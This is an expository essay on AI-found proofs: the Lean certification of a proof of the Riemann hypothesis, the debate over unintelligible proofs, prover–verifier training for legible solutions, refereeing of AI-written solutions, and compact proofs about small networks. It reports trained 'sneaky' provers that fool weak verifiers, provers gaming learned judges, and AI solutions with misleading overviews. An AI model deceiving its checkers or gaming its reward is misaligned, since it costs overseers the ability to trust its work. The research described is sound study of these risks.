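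Not everyone was ready to rely on the October result. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) lists reasons for caution, including that most of the 722 papers are unreadable and that AI systems sometimes mistranslate statements into Lean. According to *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), the quasi-Riemann paper's main theorem covers three families of functions, but OpenAI describes a formalization of only the two best-known ones.

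### The certification of Alpöge's proof

Alpöge finished his proof on a Sunday night and announced it the following Friday. He admitted he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He had guided Claude to what he thought was the right approach, and Claude then went well beyond what he knew. He published only the Lean code because he thought any text he could produce quickly would be unreadable.

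The figure of 250,000 pages sometimes given for the proof's length is wrong. It comes from a joke in Alpöge's announcement. He had amused himself by having the argument written out in prose, and the text had passed 250,000 pages. Theorem 1 began with the observation that a number different from 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He did not publish the text.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They went through the four questions that Buzzard had proposed nine days earlier for any proof "checked in Lean".

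Alpöge used Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory have vetted. It says that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is a technicality that arises because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. To rule out a statement gap, a reader must examine one line and the Mathlib definitions behind it. OpenAI's August statements, by comparison, had 218 custom definitions.

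Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without errors on the day of the announcement (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By the next day, dozens of people had done the same and obtained identical exported proofs.

Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared the statement with what Alpöge's code proves, and both showed an exact match.

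Sutherland exported the proof to a 62-gigabyte file of elementary steps. Nothing in the file is executed, so malicious code hidden in the Lean sources couldn't interfere with a checker that reads it. One independent kernel, nanoda, accepted the file after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, also come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. This is the best available answer to anyone who suspects that Lean's kernel has another undiscovered bug.

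Sutherland had Lean list every axiom behind the theorem. The list contained only the three standard axioms that Mathlib uses throughout. An assumed step or an unfilled placeholder would have appeared as an extra item. The first axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third ensures that when a proof groups objects by some relation, related objects end up in the same group.

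Some of the checking programs stopped before finishing, but none of them rejected anything. A kernel called lean4lean ran out of its allotted steps on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers stopped because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. The log is easier to trust because it records these problems.

Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped check a proof that Claude had found. This isn't a serious weakness, because the result comes from the kernels rather than from Claude's opinion. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and repeat the test.

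### What people had worked out by early December

On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results by how well digested they were, with Alpöge's last. He expected that digesting it would take some time, but noted that there was at least a human author to talk to. After a first look, he thought the proof used the full strength of the Langlands programme, a large web of connections between number theory and symmetry.

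People found the overall plan within hours. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two familiar steps that follow from it. The estimate concerns a weighted count of primes and their powers, in which each power n of a prime p, up to y, adds log p × (y/n − 1). For y = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute a total of 9.114. The smooth approximation y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is about 0.577, gives 9.092. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference between the count and the approximation can't be more than about 0.046 times the square root of y, which is 0.146 for y = 10.

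A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave to this difference whose height grows like y to the power 0.6. Because the wave rises as well as falls, it would eventually exceed any upper bound that grows more slowly than that. To rule out such zeros, it is enough to prove an upper bound that grows barely faster than the square root of y, on long stretches that start arbitrarily far out. No lower bound is needed. The actual proof bounds a combination of several such counts, weighted so that the waves from different counts can't cancel. Once there are no zeros to the right of the line, symmetry rules them out on the left. A student who has taken a course in complex analysis could follow most of this argument.

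The ceiling is the hard estimate to prove. Axiom summarizes the method in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026). The proof takes one determinant, a number computed from a square table of other numbers, and bounds it from above and below by different methods. The main parts of the two bounds agree, and the remaining parts give the ceiling on the prime count. The proof constructs the determinant using a chain of about √x theta lifts, or a thousand when x is a million. Each lift carries a highly symmetric function from one setting to another.

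Alpöge regards the argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a version of the hypothesis in finite number systems. Stepanov limited the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero m times at each solution, there are at most d/m solutions. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. In the new proof, each theta lift stands in for one repetition, and the length of the chain of lifts was Claude's idea.

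None of this explains why the upper and lower bounds on the determinant hold. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, published a 164-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026), on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. Claude and two other AI systems helped him write it. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026), published on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation, but Holtz states that it doesn't derive the key arithmetic bound. Both accounts explain how the upper bound implies the Riemann hypothesis, but neither fully explains why the bound holds.

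Work on shortening the formal proof moved faster than work on explaining it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein puts its compact edition at about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an edition meant to be readable at about 300,000. The compact edition passed checks by six kernels. Even the readable edition is shorter than Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, so a team of specialists could plausibly read it. Alpöge had predicted large simplifications and said he might have built many odd choices into the argument.

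On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main mathematics lecture theatre at Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Thorne is an expert on the Langlands programme, so he was well placed to explain the difficult half of the proof.

People and AI systems had also begun to build on the method. On 29 November Axiom extended it to a large class of number fields, and formalized the deduction of the new theorems from three published results. Thurston expected new mathematics to come from a community that had absorbed a proof's ideas, but Axiom's paper appeared nine days after the proof, which no published account fully explained to human readers. If AI systems can extend a method before people can explain it, new theorems are no longer a reliable sign that anyone understands the method.

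### Theorems that depended on the Riemann hypothesis

Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". The certificate turned them into ordinary theorems at once, because nobody has to know why the hypothesis is true to draw their conclusions. For example, Schoenfeld's limit of 2.2 trillion on the error in the estimated number of primes below 10²⁴ no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

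An inequality that Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002 illustrates what certification provides and what it leaves out. For a whole number n, let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the divisors of n never add up to more than H + e^H × log H. The divisors of 12, for example, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the formula gives 28.3. The inequality is now known to hold for every whole number, including those too large to test, but the certificate doesn't explain why 12 comes so close to the limit or why no number exceeds it.

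Work on the de Bruijn–Newman constant, Λ, shows how quickly a conditional result can become obsolete. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when Λ ≤ 0, and in 2018 Brad Rodgers and Tao proved that Λ ≥ 0. In October, *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* used OpenAI's ceiling of 7/8 to lower the upper bound from 0.2, the best unconditional value, to 0.13963. Its theorem includes the ceiling as an explicit assumption because its author had examined neither OpenAI's proof nor the Lean code and didn't want the result to depend on what became of them. A few weeks later, Alpöge's proof implied that Λ is exactly 0.

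Alpöge's code also proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for instance, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Sutherland points out that "GRH" on his page means only these functions, so the certificate covers less than the phrase "generalized Riemann hypothesis" may suggest. It is still enough to settle some well-known conditional results. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number n is prime, which is certain to be right if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Later work showed that under this assumption the test need only try numbers up to 2(log n)², about 106,000 of them when n has 100 digits. The test is now certain without the assumption, though since 2002 mathematicians have had a slower test that doesn't need it.

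Other proofs assume the hypothesis for more complicated functions. They include Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Artin's conjecture on primitive roots and Dunn and Radziwiłł's proof, published in 2024, of a conjecture about cubic Gauss sums, which are central to the quasi-Riemann proof. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a ladder of conjectures on which Alpöge's proof climbed two rungs at once, and says that attention has moved to the next. Twenty years ago, "assuming GRH" could mean either of the upper rungs, so somebody has to read each paper to find out whether its theorem is now unconditional.

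The November proof may also have added fewer consequences than its fame suggests. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine in October that, at least in a sense, "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH". For many purposes, a proof that experts could explain had already given mathematicians most of what they needed, and the full hypothesis mainly sharpened the numbers.

### Whether an unintelligible derivation is a proof

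The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that a certified derivation is enough. They first set out their view in September, after OpenAI announced its proof about the equations of fluid flow. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. A logical proof is a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on to other experts and use to make progress. The two used to occur together because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, but AI has made it possible to have a logical proof without an intelligible one.

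On this view, a genuine proof must be both logical and intelligible, so a certified answer that nobody can follow is not yet a solution. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof "secures certainty". They also hold insightful work to the logical requirement, citing Thurston's theorem on Haken manifolds as a major insight that fell short of it. They add that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars each for the Riemann hypothesis and the fluid flow problem, wants proofs because they give understanding as well as certainty.

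After Alpöge's announcement, De Toffoli and Duede added an argument about knowledge in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They say mathematicians value proofs because they give reasons to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word. People rely on colleagues all the time, but in principle anyone can check a proof for herself. For that, they say, proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable. It seems to follow that someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted it has been told it is true but hasn't been given a proof in the full sense.

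This argument combines a demand for reasons that are independent of other people's word with a demand for ideas, and the two are better kept apart. A number theorist who downloads the exported proof and runs con-leche on her own computer isn't relying on Alpöge's or Sutherland's word that the deductions are valid. She does rely on the checker, her processor and the people who vetted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but a reader of a journal article relies on dozens of cited theorems that she has never checked. The kernel therefore meets the first demand about as well as ordinary practice does. It doesn't provide ideas, and De Toffoli and Duede have a good case on that point.

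Duede's earlier work also supports separating the demands. He and Davey held that Appel and Haken's program could give people a priori knowledge of the four-colour theorem. If they are right, there is even more reason to think that a kernel that applies a fixed list of logical rules can give such knowledge. Their doubts about neural networks don't apply here, because nobody has to trust the network that found the proof.

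Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis because of the certificate won't run a checker, so they rely on testimony. That testimony is unusually good because dozens of people repeated the compilation and several groups separately wrote kernels in different programming languages. An error would have to get past all of them. A kernel would also have rejected the faulty step that experts missed in Wiles's first proof.

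Another difficulty is that a proof can become intelligible gradually. If a number theorist publishes a complete and readable account next spring, De Toffoli and Duede would apparently have to say that nobody had fully proved the Riemann hypothesis until then, although Schoenfeld's bound and Lagarias's inequality had been certain since November. That is not absurd, since mathematicians treated Perelman's papers with some reserve until specialists had worked through them. But those specialists were still finding out whether Perelman was right, and nobody working on Alpöge's proof still needs to find out whether it is correct. De Toffoli and Duede would also have to say how many people need to understand an argument before it counts, because very few could follow the quasi-Riemann proof either.

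The opposing view is that mathematicians already know the theorem, and that its explanation will follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they had full confidence in the proof and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Tao expected digestion to take time but didn't suggest that the theorem was in doubt until then. This side seems right about what people know, and De Toffoli and Duede nearly concede this when they say that formal proof secures certainty. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call the present state of affairs a proof or a solution, which matters for prizes and credit but not for anyone who wants to use the theorem.

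The quasi-Riemann proof is only weak evidence that the explanation will follow, because that proof came with a paper, joined ideas that specialists already knew, and appeared in a field where several of them were working on closely related problems. The four-colour theorem is evidence that the explanation may not follow, since fifty years of work have produced better certificates but no short reason why the theorem is true. But the four-colour proofs are long because they contain thousands of separate cases, whereas Sernau's version suggests that most of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's proof were avoidable. The estimate that Rubinstein and Holtz have yet to explain also belongs to well-developed theories, and many experts have good reason to study it.

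## Training AI to write solutions that people can check

If AI provers wrote clearly, people would have much less work to do afterwards. That work is already piling up. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of AI agents to work in several scientific fields, and within weeks had more notes, drafts and formal proofs than they could review in months. They also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Of those whose work AI had sped up, 46% said that checking the results took over a quarter of the time saved.

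In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model can learn to write solutions that are easier to check. They first trained a model on school word problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. People with limited time became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably.

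### How the prover–verifier game works

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Cem Anil and others had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. A prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, the prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The next verifier can learn from the sneaky solutions, which expose the current verifier's weak points.

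The training aims for both completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always solves the problem correctly and the verifier accepts the solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. In an idealized version of the game, which real neural networks only approximate, a prover can be any rule that assigns solutions to problems. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in this version both properties hold exactly when the players are in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a way of judging, the provers respond as well as they can, and nobody gains by changing.

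The team used GSM, a standard collection of school word problems with known numerical answers, and added about 100,000 problems that ChatGPT had generated. They kept half of the training problems for the prover and half for the verifier. Each round then went as follows:

1. They trained a verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, taken from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. It learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
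2. They trained the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning, until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
3. They added the new prover's solutions to the examples for the next verifier.

Both models went back to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the verifier's examples changed.

The prover's reward depends on how the verifier scores a solution compared with others for the same problem. Suppose the scores average 2 and a correct solution scores 3.5. Its reward is 1.5 in the helpful role and −1.5 in the sneaky role. A wrong solution with the same score gets the opposite rewards. Any solution that doesn't score above average gets −1, whatever its role or answer, so the prover can't get a positive reward without convincing the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first,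 but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning much about mathematics.

Two of the sneaky prover's solutions show how it changed. An early one, about a boy selling lemonade, rambles about what lemonade is and whether he had a plan. A later one is about two flatmates sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, where a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. It adds up the areas correctly, explains why they must buy whole gallons, and concludes that each owes $100. Its only mistake is giving 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to four gallons instead of three. The correct answer is $75 each.

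The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly. These limits are rough because the team hadn't tuned every setting, but the last result suggests that the prover learned to write clearly because the verifier was weak.

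### The cost of legibility

The team then tested whether solutions that suited a small model also suited people. They hired 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. The judges had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The team left out four judges who did no better than chance.

As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions. The trained prover solved substantially more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, had earlier called this kind of loss a legibility tax.

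Training for readability may reduce accuracy less than the experiment implies, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model solve the problem without having to make its working readable, and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution. This would also avoid rewarding the first model for making its working look good, a reward that might teach it to hide its intentions.

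The study's most encouraging result is that training a model to write solutions a small model could check also made them easier for people to check. This surprised the team, since the training used no human judgement. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

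The study also used only easy problems with known answers. During training, a solution counted as correct if its final number was right, even if the argument was bad. Most research theorems can't be graded this way, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the argument needs checking.

### Other verifiers

Later work moved to harder mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes competition proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded, and another model to check whether the faults the verifier reported were real. It rewarded the prover for good grades and for assessing its own proofs honestly. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The method is closely related to OpenAI's, but it has no sneaky role and aims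 to make proofs rigorous rather than easy for people to read.

*QEDBench* (2026) finds that AI judges consistently give university-level proofs higher marks than human experts do. A prover trained against such a judge can earn reward for proofs that an expert would fail. One possible remedy is to give the judge a more structured proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a format that puts the theorem in a separate block, so that a model can check whether it matches the original problem without reading the whole proof.

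A proof assistant's kernel is a much sounder verifier than any language model. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof against the proof assistant Lean, and the system solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But training against a kernel doesn't reward clear writing, because a kernel can check a proof of almost any length and in any order, as one did with the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof. In this respect, a kernel resembles the verifier that was as large as the prover. A company that wants reliable, readable proofs could use the kernel to check correctness and a weaker reader to judge the writing.

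### What referees thought of AI solutions

The mathematicians who run First Proof, the test on unpublished research problems that Tao described, didn't grade its first batch, in February 2026. According to Harvard FAS, they found some of the AI solutions almost impossible to vet.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on ten problems, each with a human solution of at most eight pages. The systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call public AI models many times to attempt a problem and check the result. About 30 experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Of the 39 solutions, the editors rated five essentially flawless and twelve as needing only minor revisions, so seventeen passed.

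The referees also commented on the writing, but its quality had little effect on the ratings. The organizers told them not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition. A pass in the second batch therefore mainly certifies that a solution is correct.

The sixth problem, about a grid-like structure built from a tree, shows the difference. Two solutions earned the top rating. One referee said the first followed the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Experts disagreed about how legible the second was. Another referee called it "pretty routine to check" but not much use for insight, while a colleague found it hard to check line by line.

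Other reports describe solutions that were readable in places where the mathematics was not sound, or the reverse:

- One correct solution to the first problem included an overview of its strategy that a referee called misleading at best and possibly false. The proof didn't depend on the overview, so the solution still passed.
- A solution to the eighth problem was lucid, but gave only a vague paragraph and irrelevant citations at the most important step. The referees rejected it.
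- A solution to the fifth problem cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (with exceptions too rare to affect a probability). This happened at the very point that the solution itself called key, and non-experts would have had trouble finding it.

Nobody had trained these systems to be sneaky, but the last two failures resemble the sneaky prover's later work, with careful text around one bad step. Abouzaid and colleagues found, as Tao did, that AI-written proofs often cover the hardest steps only briefly. A reader who spreads her time evenly over the text will spend most of it on the parts least likely to be wrong.

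In the third batch, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong solution could get a negative mark for correctness, while a blank or an admitted partial result got zero. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one gains, a system should submit only when it is more than 50% sure. Siege, a system from Anthropic, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system that admits it has no proof saves an overseer more time than one that writes up a bad proof nicely.

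The best system, an academic harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for a total of $36, compared with $1,888 for ProofCouncil. But First Proof (2026) reports that about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition. Four got full marks, so the system could write well but not reliably. It had solved six problems in the second batch, but *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two sets of results because the problems and scoring changed.

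A company could use exposition scores like these as a training reward, but referees are scarce. Thirty experts spent two days grading a few dozen solutions, while reinforcement learning usually needs many thousands of judgements. The company would have to train a model to imitate the referees, and the prover would then learn to write whatever that model scores highly. Tao connects this problem with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He thinks generative AI is especially likely to cause this problem because it is unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is meant to measure.

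### An easy proof to check with a hidden idea

In the prover–verifier game, a solution is legible if a limited reader accepts it when it is right and can't be fooled by a similar one that is wrong. Legibility in this sense means that a person can certify the solution. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish it from explaining how the model reasoned, and say that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. Their prompt told the prover to maximize the user's understanding, but the reward depended only on the answer's correctness and the verifier's score.

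A small example shows what such a reward leaves out. Multiply any four consecutive whole numbers and add 1, and the result is always a perfect square. For instance, 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 + 1 = 361, which is 19². Here is a proof:

1. n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) = n⁴ + 6n³ + 11n² + 6n.
2. (n² + 3n + 1)² = n⁴ + 6n³ + 11n² + 6n + 1.
3. The second expression is the first plus 1, so the product plus 1 is a square.

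Anyone who can expand brackets can check each line, but the reader doesn't learn where n² + 3n + 1 comes from or why adding 1 works.

Another proof multiplies the outer two numbers and the inner two separately. The outer pair gives n² + 3n, and the inner pair gives n² + 3n + 2. These differ by 2, so if x is the number between them, n² + 3n + 1, the product of all four is (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1. Adding 1 gives x².

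A judge with 45 seconds would probably accept either proof, and might accept the first sooner, so a reward for legibility gives no reason to prefer the second. But the second proof better prepares a reader to work out what to add to the product of four consecutive odd numbers to get a square. That reader can again multiply the outer pair and the inner pair. If the smallest number is n, the products are n² + 6n and n² + 6n + 8. Each is 4 away from their midpoint, so the answer is 4², or 16. For example, 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 121, which is 11². A reader of the first proof has to guess a new square or experiment.

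### Rewarding what readers can do

The odd-number question suggests a more direct reward. One group of readers gets the solution, another gets only the answer, and both groups then try a related problem. The reward is the difference between their success rates, which measures how much readers learned from the solution. This fits Avigad's view that understanding consists of abilities.

In 2023 Harsh Kumar and colleagues ran an experiment on school mathematics. People practised on test problems, and some saw explanations written by a language model while others saw only the correct answers. Those who had seen explanations did better when they later worked on problems without help. This shows that AI explanations can teach people something they can use, at least at this level. The researchers didn't use the results to train the model.

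A prover trained on such a reward could still cheat. If it could predict the follow-up question, it could include the answer in its solution, for example that the number to add for consecutive odd numbers is 16. If the questions varied, it could state without explanation that for four numbers with equal gaps, the number to add is the fourth power of the gap, which is 1 for consecutive numbers and 16 for consecutive odd ones. Readers who had memorized this rule would pass many tests, but they would be stuck on n(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 5), where the gaps are unequal and pairing still works. The outer pair gives n² + 5n and the inner pair n² + 5n + 6, so the number to add is 3², or 9. Examiners would therefore have to choose some questions after seeing the solution and keep inventing new kinds.

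Asking readers whether they understood would be much easier, but their answers may be misleading. In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard compared physics students who solved problems in class with students who heard polished lectures on the same material. Those who solved problems learned more but felt that they had learned less. A model rewarded according to readers' ratings would probably learn to write more like the lectures.

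A study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, found a similar gap with AI. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it. On a later exam with no AI, they did 17% worse than those students, but didn't think they had learned less. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers mostly avoided this harm. The students could ask for answers, so the study is more about relying on a chatbot than about reading proofs, but it shows that people can overestimate what they are able to do after using an AI system.

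A model could produce this feeling without writing anything false. It might introduce the first proof above by saying that the hidden symmetry of four consecutive numbers forces their product to lie just below a square. This sounds insightful and is roughly true, but it leaves out the step of pairing the two outer numbers and the two inner ones. Overly smooth exposition can have the same effect by making the difficult step look easy. The misleading overview in the First Proof solution could have done more harm, since a reader who trusted it would have misunderstood a correct proof.

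The obvious way to get enough judgements is to replace the human readers with a model. In 2025 Edoardo Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI did something similar. They gave a teacher model problems with their solutions, and rewarded it for explanations that made a student model more likely to produce the correct solution. Other models trained on these explanations did better than models trained on reasoning from much larger models. But the reward measured what helps a language model, whose gaps in knowledge may differ from a person's. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions made easier for small models to check were also easier for people to check. The same may be true of explanations made easier to learn from, but that needs to be tested with human readers.

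Such a test is feasible for school mathematics but much harder for research mathematics. If half of readers can solve a related problem after reading an ordinary write-up, and 60% can after reading a better one, researchers would need nearly 400 readers in each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. First Proof found three referees for each problem in its second batch. Researchers could instead test graduate students across many problems and look for an average effect. This might show whether one system explains better than another, but not whether readers have understood a particular proof.

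## Proofs about how a small neural network behaves

Researchers have measured something close to understanding, without testing any readers, for theorems about how often a neural network gives the right answer. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. Anyone with the file can look at the weights, but this doesn't show how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from the weights what algorithm the network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such knowledge to prove theorems about networks, then compares each proof's length with how much of the mechanism it uses.

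### A network that finds the largest number

The team trained 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, from different random starting points. Each has about 8,300 weights. It takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest, so for 12, 5, 40, 8 the correct output is 40. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences. The team used another 604 networks, trained on sequences of various lengths, as a further test.

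Each theorem gives a lower bound on the share of all possible sequences that a particular network gets right. Its proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design, and a record of running that calculation on the particular network's weights. The record is much longer than the general argument, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem has a similar two-part structure.

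### From every input to a few facts about the mechanism

The simplest proof runs the network on every sequence and counts the correct answers. With 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences of four. A computer can check them all, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the count by 64, so there are about 10¹⁸ sequences of ten. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of only ten fragments. Where the brute-force proof is feasible, it gives the exact accuracy but, like the sixteen divisions for the calculator keys, does not explain the result.

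A shorter proof has to use the network's mechanism, which is simple. The network assigns each number in the sequence a share of its attention, giving a number about 3.4 times as much as a number smaller by one. If the two largest are 40 and 39, they get roughly 77% and 23%. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these shares, so 40 gets the highest score. The order of the sequence hardly affects the result, nor does a second route by which the last number can affect the output directly.

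The second proof relies on the network combining the numbers by a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst of the values it averages. To show that the network is right on 12, 5, 40, 8, the proof can check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 12, 12, 40, 8 and 5, 5, 40, 8. These contain at most three different numbers, so the proof checks triples of numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or about 262,000. Longer sequences add relatively little work. The proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and guarantees an accuracy of about 95%.

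To make the proof shorter still, Gross and colleagues had to avoid going through triples. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that the proof can treat them as a group and assume the worst one. They also analyzed different parts of the network separately, which can lose a lot of information. Suppose one part gives the right answer a lead of 10 points when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd. Another part gives 0 when it is even and 10 when it is odd, plus or minus 1. The total lead is never below 9, but adding the two worst cases gives 0 − 1 = −1, which guarantees nothing. They fixed this by moving the second part's averages, 0 and 10, into the first part before looking for worst cases. The first part is then always 10 and the leftover is at worst −1, so the guaranteed lead is 9. With the real networks, this trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 35% to 70%.

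The team wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the proof by triples, and 100 variants of the shorter kind. The table gives average results for five of them.

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Triples of numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Shorter proof, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
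| Shorter proof, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Shorter proof with simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

Shorter proofs therefore give weaker guarantees. Even the 95% guarantee allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, although the average network makes only about 13,000.

### What proof length measures

The last column is the team's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts "unexplained dimensions", the quantities someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Brute force requires no such assumptions, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion quantities. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions.

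Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require understanding and provide it. They could not find a way to bound the copying step with little computation, partly, they think, because they didn't fully understand how the weights carry it out. Some proofs replaced the direct effect of the last number with its average and gave almost the same guarantee, so a reader of these proofs learns that this effect is nearly the same whatever the last number is.

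Part of the correlation is nearly automatic, because a proof with fewer quantities to look up also has less to calculate. A proof's length is also meaningless without considering the strength of its guarantee. For example, a one-line proof can show that every network is at least 0% accurate, but it explains nothing.

Comparing proofs of the same length is more informative. Some of the short proofs replace the attention scores with a simple pattern that depends only on how large each number is. In a typical network this pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern, but the ratio varies. The guarantee tended to be better when the ratio was higher, even though the proof was the same length. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee. So the effect of an inaccurate account of the mechanism can be measured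 as a weaker guarantee, which is rarely possible with a misleading explanation in prose.

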